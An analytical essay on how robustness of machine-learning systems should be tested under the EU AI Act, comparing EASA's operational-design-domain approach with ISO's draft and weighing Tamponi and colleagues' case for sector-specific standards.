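In its guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks developers to first define an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which the system may operate. Developers then verify that the trained model is stable across that domain and robust in adverse conditions.

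EASA's approach is the most useful of the three for setting severity levels, because the tester can calculate them from a written domain. For example, a landing system's domain might include visibility down to 1,000 metres, where visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. The fog formula that Kar and colleagues use then gives a thickness β of 0.003 per metre, at which an object 200 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast. The tester can make this the strongest fog level inside the domain, add milder levels below it, and report any thicker fog separately as outside the domain. ISO's draft describes a domain as a set of bounded attributes, so it would allow this calculation, but it doesn't require it.

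### General rules or rules for each sector

The main public criticism of the European approach comes from Tamponi and colleagues. They argue that Article 15 gives providers too little direction, and that general standards will not fix this because systems differ in what must stay stable and under which changes. They also note that ISO's work covers only neural networks, while the Act covers many other kinds of AI. In November 2025, before the December draft came out, they doubted that Part 3 would be specific enough. The draft supports their doubt, since it leaves the choice of perturbation families, strengths and thresholds to the tester.

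Tamponi and colleagues' main example is a pair of studies that used convolutional neural networks to detect disease in images. In the first, researchers tested a network that recognises kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams compared the same measure of accuracy before and after the change, but they meant quite different things by robustness. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in assumptions lead to very different tests.

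The example is less decisive than it seems. The kidney-cancer network was trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested on slides from the University of Aachen, so that study also involved a change of source. Someone could equally attack a tuberculosis detector. The two teams may have studied different questions, and a regulator could reasonably make it a general rule that both companies run both tests.

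The JRC, which advises the Commission on this work, favours a small number of standards that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, according to Tamponi and colleagues. It expects the general standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, as their critics concede, and they cover systems that fall between sectors, such as a chatbot that answers questions about both benefits and health. Part 5 on robustness has yet to reach a public draft, so a separate standard for every sector would be unlikely to be ready by December 2027.

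Tamponi and colleagues reply that no standard can be both general and specific enough to follow. They cite the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies, which says that standards should include specifications for particular domains where relevant, and should offer at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. The text of the request supports them on this point.

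But much of the vagueness in ISO's draft has nothing to do with sectors. A system with a given failure rate is as likely to pass a test of 100 inputs in a hospital as on a road. A general standard could require a minimum confidence level, separate results for every severity level, published parameters and software versions, a check that people still agree with the expected answer, and coverage of all pairs of perturbations. Only people who know the sector can supply details such as the strength of fog or the typical errors of a hurried nurse.

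The proposal from Tamponi and colleagues divides the work in a similar way. General standards would set principles and vocabulary, and domain standards would list the relevant perturbations and their causes. A shared repository would collect tests, benchmarks and experience, and providers could suggest new methods. They want each domain's list to be exhaustive, which is hard to reconcile with their own statement that identifying every risk is unrealistic. Once passing tests from a fixed list brings a legal advantage, developers will also train on the listed perturbations, and the score will reveal less about any others. Sayem's RobustCODLite got most of its lead from this kind of training. An official list would therefore need a reserve of unpublished perturbations that differ from the published ones and are replaced as developers come to know them, but the proposal doesn't include one.
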